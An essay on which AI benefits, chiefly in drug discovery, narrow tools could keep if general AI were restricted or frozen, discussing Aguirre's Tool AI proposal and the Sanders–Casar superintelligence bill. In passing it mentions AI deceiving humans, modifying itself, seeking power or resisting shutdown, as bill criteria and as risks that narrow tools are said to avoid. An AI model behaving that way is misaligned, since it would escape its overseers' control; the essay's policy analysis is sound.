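# Which benefits of AI narrow tools can deliver, and who would lose the rest

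## What a narrow-only rule would keep, and how to sort a benefit

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns how to do a task from data or experience, rather than following instructions that somebody wrote out in full. Narrow AI systems do a single kind of job, such as reading a scan or predicting the shape of a protein, while general ones take on almost any task that a person can put into words. A number of researchers, campaigners and politicians fear that people will lose control of ever more capable general AI. Some of them would keep narrow AI and stop developing general AI, and a few would do without general AI altogether. How much people would miss general AI is a separate question from how dangerous it is, and the answer varies because the benefits that people expect of AI (new drugs and materials, weather forecasts, diagnosis, everyday help, economic growth, much longer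 lives) depend on general AI to very different degrees.

### Narrow tools and general systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the usual example of a narrow tool. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids and predicts the position of each atom, with a score for how far to trust each part of the prediction. It learned to do this from shapes that laboratories had worked out by experiment. It has no way to accept unrelated requests, such as summarising a letter.

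ChatGPT, a chatbot from the company OpenAI, accepts any text at all. One person uses it to translate a letter and the next to find the fault in a spreadsheet. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superhuman general AI, traces the difference to training. Developers train a narrow system on one task or a small family of tasks, and they have to retrain it for anything new. They train a language model to predict text, but good prediction calls for so many different abilities that the model picks up skills its makers neither planned nor foresaw. (Some people call language models narrow for this very reason, since all they do is predict words. Aguirre thinks this misleading, and it is hard to disagree.)

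A *narrow tool* is an AI system for one kind of task, with a fixed kind of input and output. A *general system* can take on many unrelated tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for. A *general assistant* is a general system that people use in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. For example, it might write a program, run it, find the error and fix it. *Superintelligence* means a hypothetical general system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

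An AI system's breadth is separate from its independence. A bot may bid in online auctions all day without supervision and do nothing else, while a small language model can discuss any subject but takes no actions.

### The claim that tools are enough

Aguirre's essay builds on that separation, sorting AI systems by autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it covers, and how well it adapts) and intelligence (how competent it is at them). Aguirre would forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, which is how the essay defines "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The least worrying systems are strong in only one, like the auction bot and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human and plays nothing else. Systems strong in two are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre would allow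 them with a great deal of care. Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI", provided people can control them.

The world would give up very little by building only narrow tools, according to *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead. Aguirre argues that tools can yield almost everything humanity wants, because people have barely begun to use the systems that already exist, and many of the most capable ones, such as those for speech, images and scientific prediction, are narrow anyway. He adds that the world already has enough experts, such as nuclear physicists, and that they need better instruments. He concedes that "immortality" and the cure of all diseases would take longer. He calls this "a real cost", but one worth accepting because people can wait.

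Aguirre does not estimate how much longer the cures would take or who would be ill in the meantime, and "almost everything" is too broad a claim to check without splitting it into separate benefits. The claim also depends on a broad definition of a tool. The essay defines Tool AI as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at about the level of an ordinary person, and guaranteed control, and its examples include advanced coding assistants. So evidence that Tool AI is enough is not evidence that narrow tools like AlphaFold are enough.

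Some advocates make the stricter case for narrow AI alone. They point out that people use separate machines to fly, fetch the shopping and do the laundry, and that together these machines would have astonished anyone in the seventeenth century. Enough narrow AI tools might likewise bring self-driving cars, automated factories and cures for most diseases. They also argue that narrow tools would be safer, because a protein predictor doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, and so has no way to start seeking power or resisting shutdown.

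They concede more than Aguirre does. A well-behaved superintelligence would have the abilities of every narrow tool, and could very likely do things no network of them could. Making narrow tools one at a time may also be harder and more expensive than making one general system to do the rest. And narrow tools that interact closely enough might together start to behave like the general system the policy was meant to avoid.

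Cars and washing machines work because people drive them, load them and call the repairer. Advocates who compare narrow AI to these machines do not dwell on this dependence, which weakens the comparison. A society with only narrow tools would also rely on people's general abilities to choose the problem, pick the tool, carry its output to the next tool and explain the result to whoever needs it. This may be impossible for a person with no doctor, lawyer or teacher within reach, though a university hospital could manage it without much difficulty.

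### Where the line falls

People who agree that there should be a line disagree about where to draw it. Aguirre would keep general assistants, and wants new ones that are widely available to the public and have a legal duty of loyalty to their users, much as a lawyer has to a client. Stricter advocates hope to get the benefits of AI from tools like AlphaFold.

Even AlphaFold's classification is debatable. Aguirre lists it as narrow, together with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and lists MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned several different games, as general-purpose. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review for governments, counts some models that predict the structure of molecules as general-purpose. Both classifications are defensible, because a model that handles proteins, DNA and drug-like compounds serves many purposes, all within biology, and the answer depends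 on whether one counts purposes or fields. Such a model is a narrow tool by the definition above, since it always takes in molecules and produces structures, but a law with a looser definition could count it as general-purpose.

A change in wording can alter which AI systems a ban covers, as an American bill shows. In early September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a plan to ban superintelligence. Their summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence mainly by breadth, as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition also covered AI capable of disempowering humanity. The bill they introduced on 23 September set a higher threshold, requiring a system to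 beat people in most domains or tasks, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). An assistant that roughly equals an ordinary professional in many fields might well meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

Two further parts of the bill cover less advanced systems. The first would pause work on "advanced AI", meaning any system whose training takes $10^{25}$ or more arithmetic operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, so the pause would begin at half the scale of a three-year-old model. After the pause, Stan adds, a company would need a charter from the department to make or sell such systems. Most specialist science models should fall below the threshold, if Aguirre is right that leading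 narrow systems use far less computation.

The other part bans any system that shows a "precursor" of superintelligence. Precursors include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). None of these criteria depends on the amount of computation, and the weapons criterion does not obviously depend on the system's breadth either. Read literally, it could cover a narrow tool that designs molecules.

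Reason's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw the assistants people use now. The bill lists six precursors, any one of which is enough to bring a system under the ban, and it covers possessing a system as well as developing or deploying it. One precursor is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors' own press release says that today's models automate research. The piece's argument is therefore a fair reading of the bill's wording, at least for the leading models. Roll Call reported that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs", but neither remark settles what would happen to a general assistant already in use.

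The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). By mid-November Casar was also promoting a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI.

These disagreements lead to two policies, which differ considerably in what people would lose. A *narrow-only rule* permits narrow tools and withdraws or forbids general systems. This is the strict position, and it takes away something people already have. A *freeze* keeps today's general systems in use and forbids more capable ones. Aguirre's proposal is closer to a freeze, and so is the Sanders–Casar pause if it lets existing models stay in use. According to Reason's reading, the Sanders–Casar bill goes some way towards a narrow-only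 rule, although smaller general systems without any precursor would remain legal.

The benefits lost to a freeze also depend on its date. In a March 2025 essay, Aguirre considered systems manageable if they stayed comparable to "today's most cutting-edge systems". A freeze in December 2026 would keep much more capable assistants than a freeze in March 2025, so it would give up less.

### Three questions to ask of a benefit

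**Can a developer fix the task in advance, as inputs, outputs and training data?** Training requires a way to score the system's outputs. An image-recognition system, for instance, gives a probability for each possible label, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the right one. Training raises that score by making small adjustments to the system's internal numbers, a huge number of times. Aguirre infers that developers could probably construct a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, and train a narrow system to do it better than a person.

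"Well-defined" is the most important condition there. Predicting protein structure qualifies because the input is a sequence, the output is a set of coordinates, and laboratories had already published well over a hundred thousand solved structures to learn from. Helping a tenant with a letter from the landlord does not qualify, because the tenant may next ask about a rash or a tax form, and nobody can list the requests in advance. A task can also be clearly specified but lack the data needed to train a tool. "Name a compound that cures this disease" has an obvious input and output, but if nobody has ever cured the disease, there are no right answers to learn from.

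**Does the output reach a person without a general system in between?** AlphaFold produces a file of coordinates that a structural biologist can use directly. A patient can do nothing with the file, and benefits only if biologists, chemists, trial doctors and finally a physician each do their part. People carry out all of these steps, so the benefit does not require a general system. The answer would be the same if some steps used ordinary software with a fixed display or a printed leaflet.

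The same narrow tool can benefit one person and not another. Suppose it reads a scan correctly and prints the finding in medical language. A patient with a specialist learns what the finding means that afternoon, but a patient who has no specialist and would have asked a general assistant can't act on it.

**How much does a general system add, and how soon?** Even where a narrow tool does the central job well, a general system may speed up the work around it, such as reading the literature, writing the code and deciding what to try next. It may also help build the narrow tool. Timing matters as well as size, because a small improvement next year can be worth more to someone who is dying than a large one in thirty years.

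Researchers can measure what people do with today's assistants, so they can observe at least part of what would be lost under a narrow-only rule. A freeze would forgo the benefits of systems that do not yet exist, so every figure for that loss is a forecast. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. If that continues, the benefits would arrive sooner, and each year of a freeze would forgo more of them.

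The answers determine how a benefit is classified for each group of people. It is *preserved* if it still reaches them at about the same time, *delayed* if it reaches them later, and *lost* if it never does. For people who have nobody else to ask, open-ended help is lost under a narrow-only rule but preserved under a freeze to the extent that today's assistants already provide it.

### Forgone benefit as a subtraction

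The *forgone benefit* of a narrow-only rule, for some group $g$, is what the group would gain with general systems minus what it gains with narrow tools alone:

$$F_g = B_g(\text{general}) - B_g(\text{narrow})$$

For a freeze, the first term is the gain with more capable general systems, and the second is the gain with narrow tools and today's general systems together. The subtraction leaves out any harm a restriction prevents, which has to be counted separately, so a large forgone benefit does not by itself show that the restriction is a mistake.

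An example with invented numbers shows the difference between delay and loss. A new drug arrives in 6 years if researchers have general systems, and in 10 years if they have only narrow tools. The drug controls a disease for as long as the patient takes it. Each year of treatment for one person during the next 20 years counts as one unit of benefit. There are three groups of 100 people. The first group has a slow form of the disease and will live through all 20 years with or without the drug. The second has a fast form and will die in 8 years without it. The third is well now and will fall ill in 12 years.

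| Group (100 people each) | With general systems | With narrow tools alone | Forgone benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow form | 1,400 | 1,000 | 400 | delayed |
| Fast form | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 | lost |
| Ill in 12 years | 800 | 800 | 0 | preserved |

The drug arrives four years late for everyone. People with the slow form miss four years of treatment and then get the same drug. People with the fast form die two years before it arrives. People who fall ill after that are unaffected by the delay.

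If $n$ is the size of the group, $T$ is the length of the period, and $t_G$ and $t_N$ are the arrival dates with general systems and with narrow tools alone, the slow group forgoes $n(T-t_G)-n(T-t_N)=n(t_N-t_G)$, or 400. $T$ cancels, so counting over 30 years instead of 20 would not change the figure. The fast group forgoes $n(T-t_G)$, which grows with every further year the patients would have lived. A benefit is lost rather than delayed when a person's own deadline (here, year 8) falls between the two arrival dates.

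Combining the groups hides these differences. The 300 people forgo 1,800 treatment-years in total, an average of six each, but none of them forgoes six years.

If the rule were a freeze instead of a narrow-only rule, today's general systems might bring the drug in 7 years, where more capable ones would have brought it in 6. The people with the fast form would still be alive when it came. Together they would forgo 100 treatment-years instead of 1,400, and the benefit to them would count as delayed rather than lost.

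## Drug discovery

A drug starts with a *target*, usually a protein that helps to cause a disease and that a medicine might block or boost. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until the body absorbs it, carries it to the right tissue and doesn't break it down too quickly. They test it in cells and animals, mainly to see whether it is toxic. It then goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and find a dose. Phase II takes up to several hundred patients and is the first real test of whether the drug works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years, according to the official American figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration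 (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether the company may sell it.

Only 7.9% of drugs that enter phase I trials win approval, according to an industry count that the think tank ITIF cites in *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). ITIF also says a drug takes more than a decade to reach the market, and research and development can cost up to $2.83 billion.

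Narrow tools can help at nearly every stage. Some rank possible targets, others design molecules or predict which ones will be toxic, and a few help to find patients for trials. Most of the effort has gone into finding molecules, and the drug-industry veteran David Shaywitz (2026) explains why in *AI in Drug R&D*, an essay on recent work by several researchers. He argues that AI does well where there is plenty of relevant data, a goal precise enough to optimise, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Finding molecules comes close to meeting those conditions, but working out whether a patient will get better does not.

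### What AlphaFold leaves undone

AlphaFold's main use in medicine comes after researchers choose a target and before they design a molecule. To design a molecule that fits a pocket in a protein, chemists need to know the pocket's shape. Finding it by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it in minutes.

Shaywitz calls this a magnificent achievement in an unusually favourable field. Researchers had a large stock of solved structures to work from, and proteins fold in much the same way in every species, so a yeast protein can help to predict a human one. Brain diseases lack these advantages. What goes wrong in a person with Alzheimer's disease may not go wrong in a mouse, and researchers can't readily take samples from living human brains.

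Researchers can't tell from a protein's predicted structure whether blocking the protein would help a patient, and a molecule that fits the protein's pocket isn't necessarily a drug. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, while only thousands of medicines are on the market. The rest may dissolve badly, fail to reach the right tissue, also act on other proteins, or work as intended without helping patients.

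Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro, divides drug development into three parts: from disease to mechanism, from mechanism to drug, and from drug to patient. Most of the visible progress has been in the second part. Shaywitz reports Koller's view that the industry is getting good at making drugs to act on a given target, but often picks the wrong target.

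Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind to turn AlphaFold into medicines, started in 2021 and raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By the end of July 2026 it had not named a drug candidate or treated a patient, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' survey *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), and its chief executive had moved the target date for a first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Five years is not long in drug development, so this is weak evidence against AlphaFold, but it suggests that protein structure was only one of several obstacles.

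### Zasocitinib, a better molecule for a familiar target

The drug closest to approval came from other narrow methods. Zasocitinib is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system makes skin cells multiply too fast, leaving itchy, scaly patches. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays immune signals. The industry already knew that blocking TYK2 works, because the FDA had approved a rival TYK2 pill, deucravacitinib, in 2022 (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*). The remaining task for chemists was to block TYK2 more thoroughly while sparing the closely related JAK enzymes, which do other jobs in the body.

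Nimbus Therapeutics, the company that found the drug, assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining physics-based simulation with machine learning. A physics-based simulation calculates the forces between the atoms of a candidate and those of the protein to estimate how tightly the two will bind. Because simulation is slow, researchers usually train a model on compounds they have already simulated or measured, use it to predict the results for thousands of others, and simulate only the most promising ones.

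In laboratory tests, the resulting molecule is more than a million times more selective for TYK2 than for the JAK enzymes, according to its owner, the Japanese company Takeda. One of its developers told the trade magazine Dermatology Times that, at the doses patients take, it should block about 91% of TYK2's activity over a day, compared with 24% for deucravacitinib. This prediction, reported in *AI-Driven Chemistry*, came from laboratory data and a model of how the body handles each drug.

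A trial in patients confirmed this in June 2026. Takeda (2026) randomly assigned 606 adults with moderate-to-severe psoriasis in eight countries to take either 30 mg of zasocitinib or 6 mg of an older drug, deucravacitinib, once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. After 16 weeks, more than 35% of the zasocitinib group had completely clear skin. That was over 2.5 times the rate in the deucravacitinib group, which implies that roughly one in seven patients on the older drug had completely clear skin.

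Takeda ran this trial on its own drug, and 16 weeks is short for a disease that can last decades. In results reported the following month, 3% of patients on zasocitinib had serious adverse events, compared with under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast, an older pill, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal. Still, this is about as good as evidence for a new drug gets before approval. The FDA has given the application priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

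If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI-discovered drug. The tracker AIAIAI.FYI lists that label as disputed and notes that Nimbus's own head of research dislikes it for a compound the company identified in 2020. The label hardly matters for a narrow-only rule, which would have allowed both the simulation and the specialist model used to find the drug.

### Rentosertib, where software also chose the target

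Rentosertib is a harder test because its makers used software to choose its target. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of mostly older people in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Untreated patients live for a median of two to three years. Approved drugs can slow the decline but do not reverse it.

The Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine began by using its program PandaOmics to look for a drug target (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*). The researchers gave the program measurements of gene activity and other molecular data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins influence one another, and text from papers, clinical trials and grant applications. Several separate algorithms each scored genes by how promising they looked. The researchers then filtered the list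 to keep only kinases, a family of enzymes that small molecules can often block, and to favour targets nobody had yet tried for this disease. The enzyme TNIK ranked first among five finalists.

The program had been validated with a test called a "time machine", in which it was trained on data published before a certain date and then checked on whether it picked out targets that drug companies took up afterwards. The test is clever but imperfect, because it measures how well a program predicts which targets will interest the industry, and many of those targets fail.

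A second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. It used structures of TNIK that laboratories had already determined experimentally, so even AlphaFold was unnecessary here. The chemists specified which pocket to fill and which part of the enzyme the molecule should bond to. The program generated molecules to match, and the team made and tested the most promising. The first molecules that bound tightly made poor medicines because they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down quickly. Another round of changes produced rentosertib. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety tests took about 18 months.

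Insilico tested the drug for 12 weeks in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Three groups of 18 took different doses, and 17 patients took a placebo. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that it rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. The smallest change that matters to a patient is about 80 mL, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

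With so few patients, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. If the groups are treated as independent, the difference between them is about 119 mL, plus or minus 130 mL, so the true effect could be large or zero.

The phase III trial of rentosertib should settle whether the drug works. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres will receive either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

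### How narrow is the software?

Nimbus's methods are narrow by almost any definition, but Insilico's are harder to classify. Ren and colleagues mention that the company's PandaOmics program includes "generative pretrained transformers", the type of model behind ChatGPT. According to BiopharmaTrend's *Beyond Legacy Tools*, PandaOmics uses language processing to draw on some 40 million documents, including patents and trial records.

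Taken as a whole, PandaOmics is a narrow tool, since it takes in disease data and produces a ranked list of genes. A law that judged components rather than products might still ban it, but Insilico would probably lose little, at least in this case. The scores that ranked TNIK first came largely from gene activity and protein networks, and a smaller model trained only on biomedical text could presumably do much of the text analysis. General assistants may contribute to drug discovery now, but they can't have contributed much to the two leading drugs, because Nimbus had its compound in 2020 and Insilico's patent application for rentosertib appeared in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

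### Failures and success rates

Two promising drugs are too few to judge the average, and other candidates have done worse. DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. Its developers finished the exploratory research in under a year, compared with the typical four and a half or so, but dropped the drug after phase I. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment proved safe in 91 adults but did not relieve itching or inflammation. Schrödinger, which specialises in physics-based simulation, stopped work on a cancer drug in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment.

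Recursion's drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain had more ambiguous results. IntuitionLabs records that half of the high-dose patients had smaller lesions, against 28% on placebo. But Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) said the trial offered little evidence that the drug worked, and Recursion abandoned the drug in May 2025. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, was a clearer disappointment. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks. Verge had hoped the drug would lower a blood marker of nerve damage, but the marker rose.

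Several groups have tried to count successes and failures across the field:

| Count | Drugs covered | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024 | 75 that had entered trials since 2015 | 21 of 24 succeeded | 4 of 10 succeeded |
| Roland, May 2026 | AI-enabled programmes at small companies, latest three years | 75% succeeded | about the same as similar programmes without AI |
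| Haque and colleagues, 2026 | 117 from 63 companies | 60 had completed it | 8 had completed it |

The first row comes from a much-cited analysis that *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises. The second comes from Roland (2026), *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, which used a small set of programmes whose use of AI the health-data company IQVIA had verified. The third comes from *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a conference abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, whose figures IntuitionLabs reports. The abstract gives the newest count of drugs, but it counts completed trials, which can include trials the drug failed.

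AI-discovered drugs seem to pass phase I more often than other drugs. About half of other drugs have historically passed, though the FDA's rule of thumb is nearer 70%, which would make the advantage much smaller. The advantage disappears in phase II, but the phase II figure is very uncertain, because four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%. None of these counts includes enough phase III trials to judge success rates in that phase.

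Part of the phase I advantage may come from choosing easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, sets out this objection from Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery, and colleagues. They point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and familiar chemistry, where unexpected problems are rarer with or without AI. This would explain the pattern fairly well, since a familiar type of molecule is likely to be safe whether or not it treats the disease.

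Even so, the phase I gain could be worthwhile. If the phase I pass rate rose from 50% to 75% and the later phases stayed the same, about 12 of every 100 drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of 8, though each would take as long as before. Shaywitz, Bender and their co-authors modelled equal improvements at different stages and found that better success around phase II would help most, which means choosing targets that drive the disease. Fewer companies are attempting this than one might expect. According to Koller's figures for 2024, about a quarter of the industry's drug–target pairs involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

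### What general systems add

Narrow tools leave people to operate them, read the literature and choose the questions. General systems could help with all three tasks, and the evidence is best for operating the tools.

Simulating a drug molecule moving inside a protein requires adding the hydrogen atoms that the experimental structure leaves out, removing debris from the crystal, choosing equations for the forces, and deciding how long to run the simulation. The blogger cwagen, who builds chemistry software for a living and admits to being biased, writes in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* that a language model can often work all this out by trial and error. With ready-made tools, the same model works faster and more reliably, and can carry out many steps in sequence, such as screening some compounds, simulating the best, and proposing twenty more.

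The same post compares a general assistant with specialist software. Chemists often identify a compound by its NMR spectrum, the signals its atoms give off in a strong magnetic field. Claude now predicts the positions of these signals about as well as, or better than, two standard programs, ChemDraw and MNova. But those programs are not the best available, and cwagen expects that newer specialist models would beat Claude comfortably. Specialist models are also far cheaper to run and easier to improve with new data. cwagen concludes that general systems will keep using narrow tools indefinitely, much as people who can do arithmetic still use calculators. cwagen has an interest in this conclusion, but the cost argument would hold even if general models became more accurate.

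A rule allowing only narrow AI would mostly keep the specialized tools for drug discovery and remove the general-purpose AI that runs them. A large drug company would have chemists run the tools instead, which would take more time and money. A small laboratory without a computational chemist might not run simulations at all.

Narrow tools' ability to read the scientific literature is harder to assess. PandaOmics mines papers for links between genes and diseases, but it can't explain why two studies disagree or suggest an experiment to decide between them, both of which a general assistant can at least attempt.

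The most striking and most disputed claim of 2026 about AI choosing research questions came from Anthropic, which announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them, according to the New York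 Times story *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both sides accept that the agents found something real, but they disagree about how much of the idea was Claude's. This matters here because a narrow tool could carry out a search with a well-specified goal. In early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did or whether they had a medical use.

### Trials set the pace

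Faster discovery shortens only the first part of drug development. Insilico says it reaches a candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with the industry's usual two and a half to four years, a saving of one to three years. If the work before trials takes three years, and trials and approval take ten, even instant discovery would cut the total by less than a quarter.

General systems have so far saved less time in the trials themselves. Researchers at Tufts University examined an AI agent from the software company Medable that helps to monitor trials. It could speed up the development of a cancer drug by about 10 weeks and save up to $5.6 million in late-stage trials, according to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026). The three phases take a cancer drug 10.8 years on average, by an estimate in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, so 10 weeks is a little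 under 2%. (An agent built for one job like this may count as a narrow tool anyway, depending on what is inside it.)

Shaywitz and Koller think biology limits how far this can go. To learn whether a drug slows a disease, doctors have to wait for the disease to progress in the people who don't get the drug, and more computing can't speed that up.

The argument is sound but explains only part of the delay. Rentosertib's phase IIa trial enrolled its first patients in June 2023, and the phase III results should come in October 2029, more than six years later. Treatment lasts 12 weeks in the first trial and a year in the second, or about 15 months in total. Most of the remaining five years goes to recruiting patients, analysing results, raising money, and planning and approving the next trial. Two years passed between the last patient's final visit in phase IIa and the first dose in phase III.

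The average gap between one trial and the next lengthened by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Roland adds that total development time in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, during a boom in the use of AI. Capable general systems could in principle shorten the gaps by finding eligible patients, drafting applications and planning the next trial before the last one ends, but so could more money and quicker regulators.

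Trials would be shorter if researchers could measure an early sign, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting for the eventual outcome. But they can trust such a marker only after trials in many patients have shown that it predicts the outcome. Validating a marker is also expensive, and Shaywitz points out that a company that pays for it helps its competitors as much as itself.

General systems might still make a large difference by picking better targets, so that fewer trials fail. If the evidence needed to do this is already scattered through papers and databases, a system that reads everything could put it together. Koller thinks most of it doesn't exist yet, and that people will have to measure far more human biology first. Forecasts that superintelligence would cure most diseases depend heavily on Koller being wrong, or on machines measuring biology much faster than people do.

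For now, a narrow-only rule would preserve most of what AI does for new drugs and delay some of it. Based on the trial evidence, the delay would be weeks, though perhaps longer in laboratories short of specialists. Patients with pulmonary fibrosis who die during that delay would lose the benefit. A freeze would give up any better drug targets that future systems might find, and nobody can yet say how much would be lost.

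### Who gets the drugs

All this concerns diseases that companies want to treat. Takeda paid $4 billion for zasocitinib, and analysts expect sales of psoriasis pills to pass $5 billion a year by 2030, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*. Psoriasis patients, who could already choose between pills and injections, will soon have a better pill. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that the number of obesity trials starting each year has grown more than fivefold in a decade. About half of the trials in Jayatunga's count of AI-discovered drugs were for cancer.

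Narrow tools work on infections too. In one of the best-known cases, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on about 2,300 compounds whose effect on the bacterium *E. coli* they had measured. They used it to search a library of existing compounds and found halicin, once a candidate diabetes drug, which kills several drug-resistant bacteria and cured infected mice. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* considers this a cleaner demonstration than an earlier one in which a generative model designed molecules to block the enzyme DDR1. Narrow tools suit this problem very well because a laboratory can find out overnight whether a compound stops bacteria growing.

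Antibiotics lack buyers. A person with psoriasis may take a pill every day for years, but a person with an infection takes an antibiotic for only a week or two, and doctors hold the newest ones in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them. When Recursion trimmed its portfolio in May 2025, the drugs it dropped included one for *Clostridioides difficile*, a dangerous gut infection common in hospitals. Drugs for parasitic diseases such as Chagas disease and leishmaniasis are even less profitable, since most patients are poor.

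AI makes discovery cheaper, which ought to help charities and public laboratories most. DeepMind gives away AlphaFold's predictions, including those for proteins from parasites that no large company is studying. A general assistant that can run chemistry software would help a university in Bolivia more than it would help Takeda, so the university would lose more under a rule that allowed only narrow tools. But trials cost far more than discovery, and neither kind of system has made them much cheaper. The $5.6 million saving the Tufts researchers found is less than 1% of the $671 million that the average cancer drug's trials cost, counting failures and the cost of capital.

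Approved drugs don't reach everyone either. According to the IQVIA Institute, 30 of the 79 new medicines launched worldwide in 2025 went on sale only in China.

Patients with neglected infections would lose little under a rule that allowed only narrow AI tools. A narrow tool can probably find a promising molecule, though a general system might help a poorer laboratory find it sooner. In either case, patients will not benefit unless a government or charity pays for the trials and then for the drug itself.

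## Materials science and weather forecasting

A new crystal, like a new drug molecule, is a long way from being a product. Someone has to make it, measure it, find a use for it and learn to produce it by the tonne. A weather forecast can help the same day if it reaches someone with a decision to make. The AI systems that produce crystals and forecasts are about equally narrow, since one kind works only on arrangements of atoms and the other only on the state of the atmosphere. But the forecasts have already reached tens of millions of farmers, many of them poor, while most of the crystals are still only database entries.

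### How a model proposes a crystal

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Batteries, computer chips and solar panels depend on crystals with particular properties, and chemists have mostly found new ones by slow trial and error. Computers can narrow the search by checking whether a proposed crystal is *stable*, meaning that it would not break down into other substances.

The check compares energies, because atoms tend to settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy. Suppose the elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.0 unit per atom, where pure A and pure B both count as zero. A model then generates a candidate crystal, A₃B. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each, for an average energy of −0.5 per atom. If the calculated energy of A₃B is −0.4, the crystal should break down into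 the mixture. If it is −0.6, the crystal counts as stable until someone finds a combination with even lower energy. Researchers call the set of lowest-energy combinations the *convex hull*.

The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, first generates candidate crystals, largely by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network then estimates each candidate's energy from its atoms and their neighbours, and GNoME uses DFT to check only the most promising.

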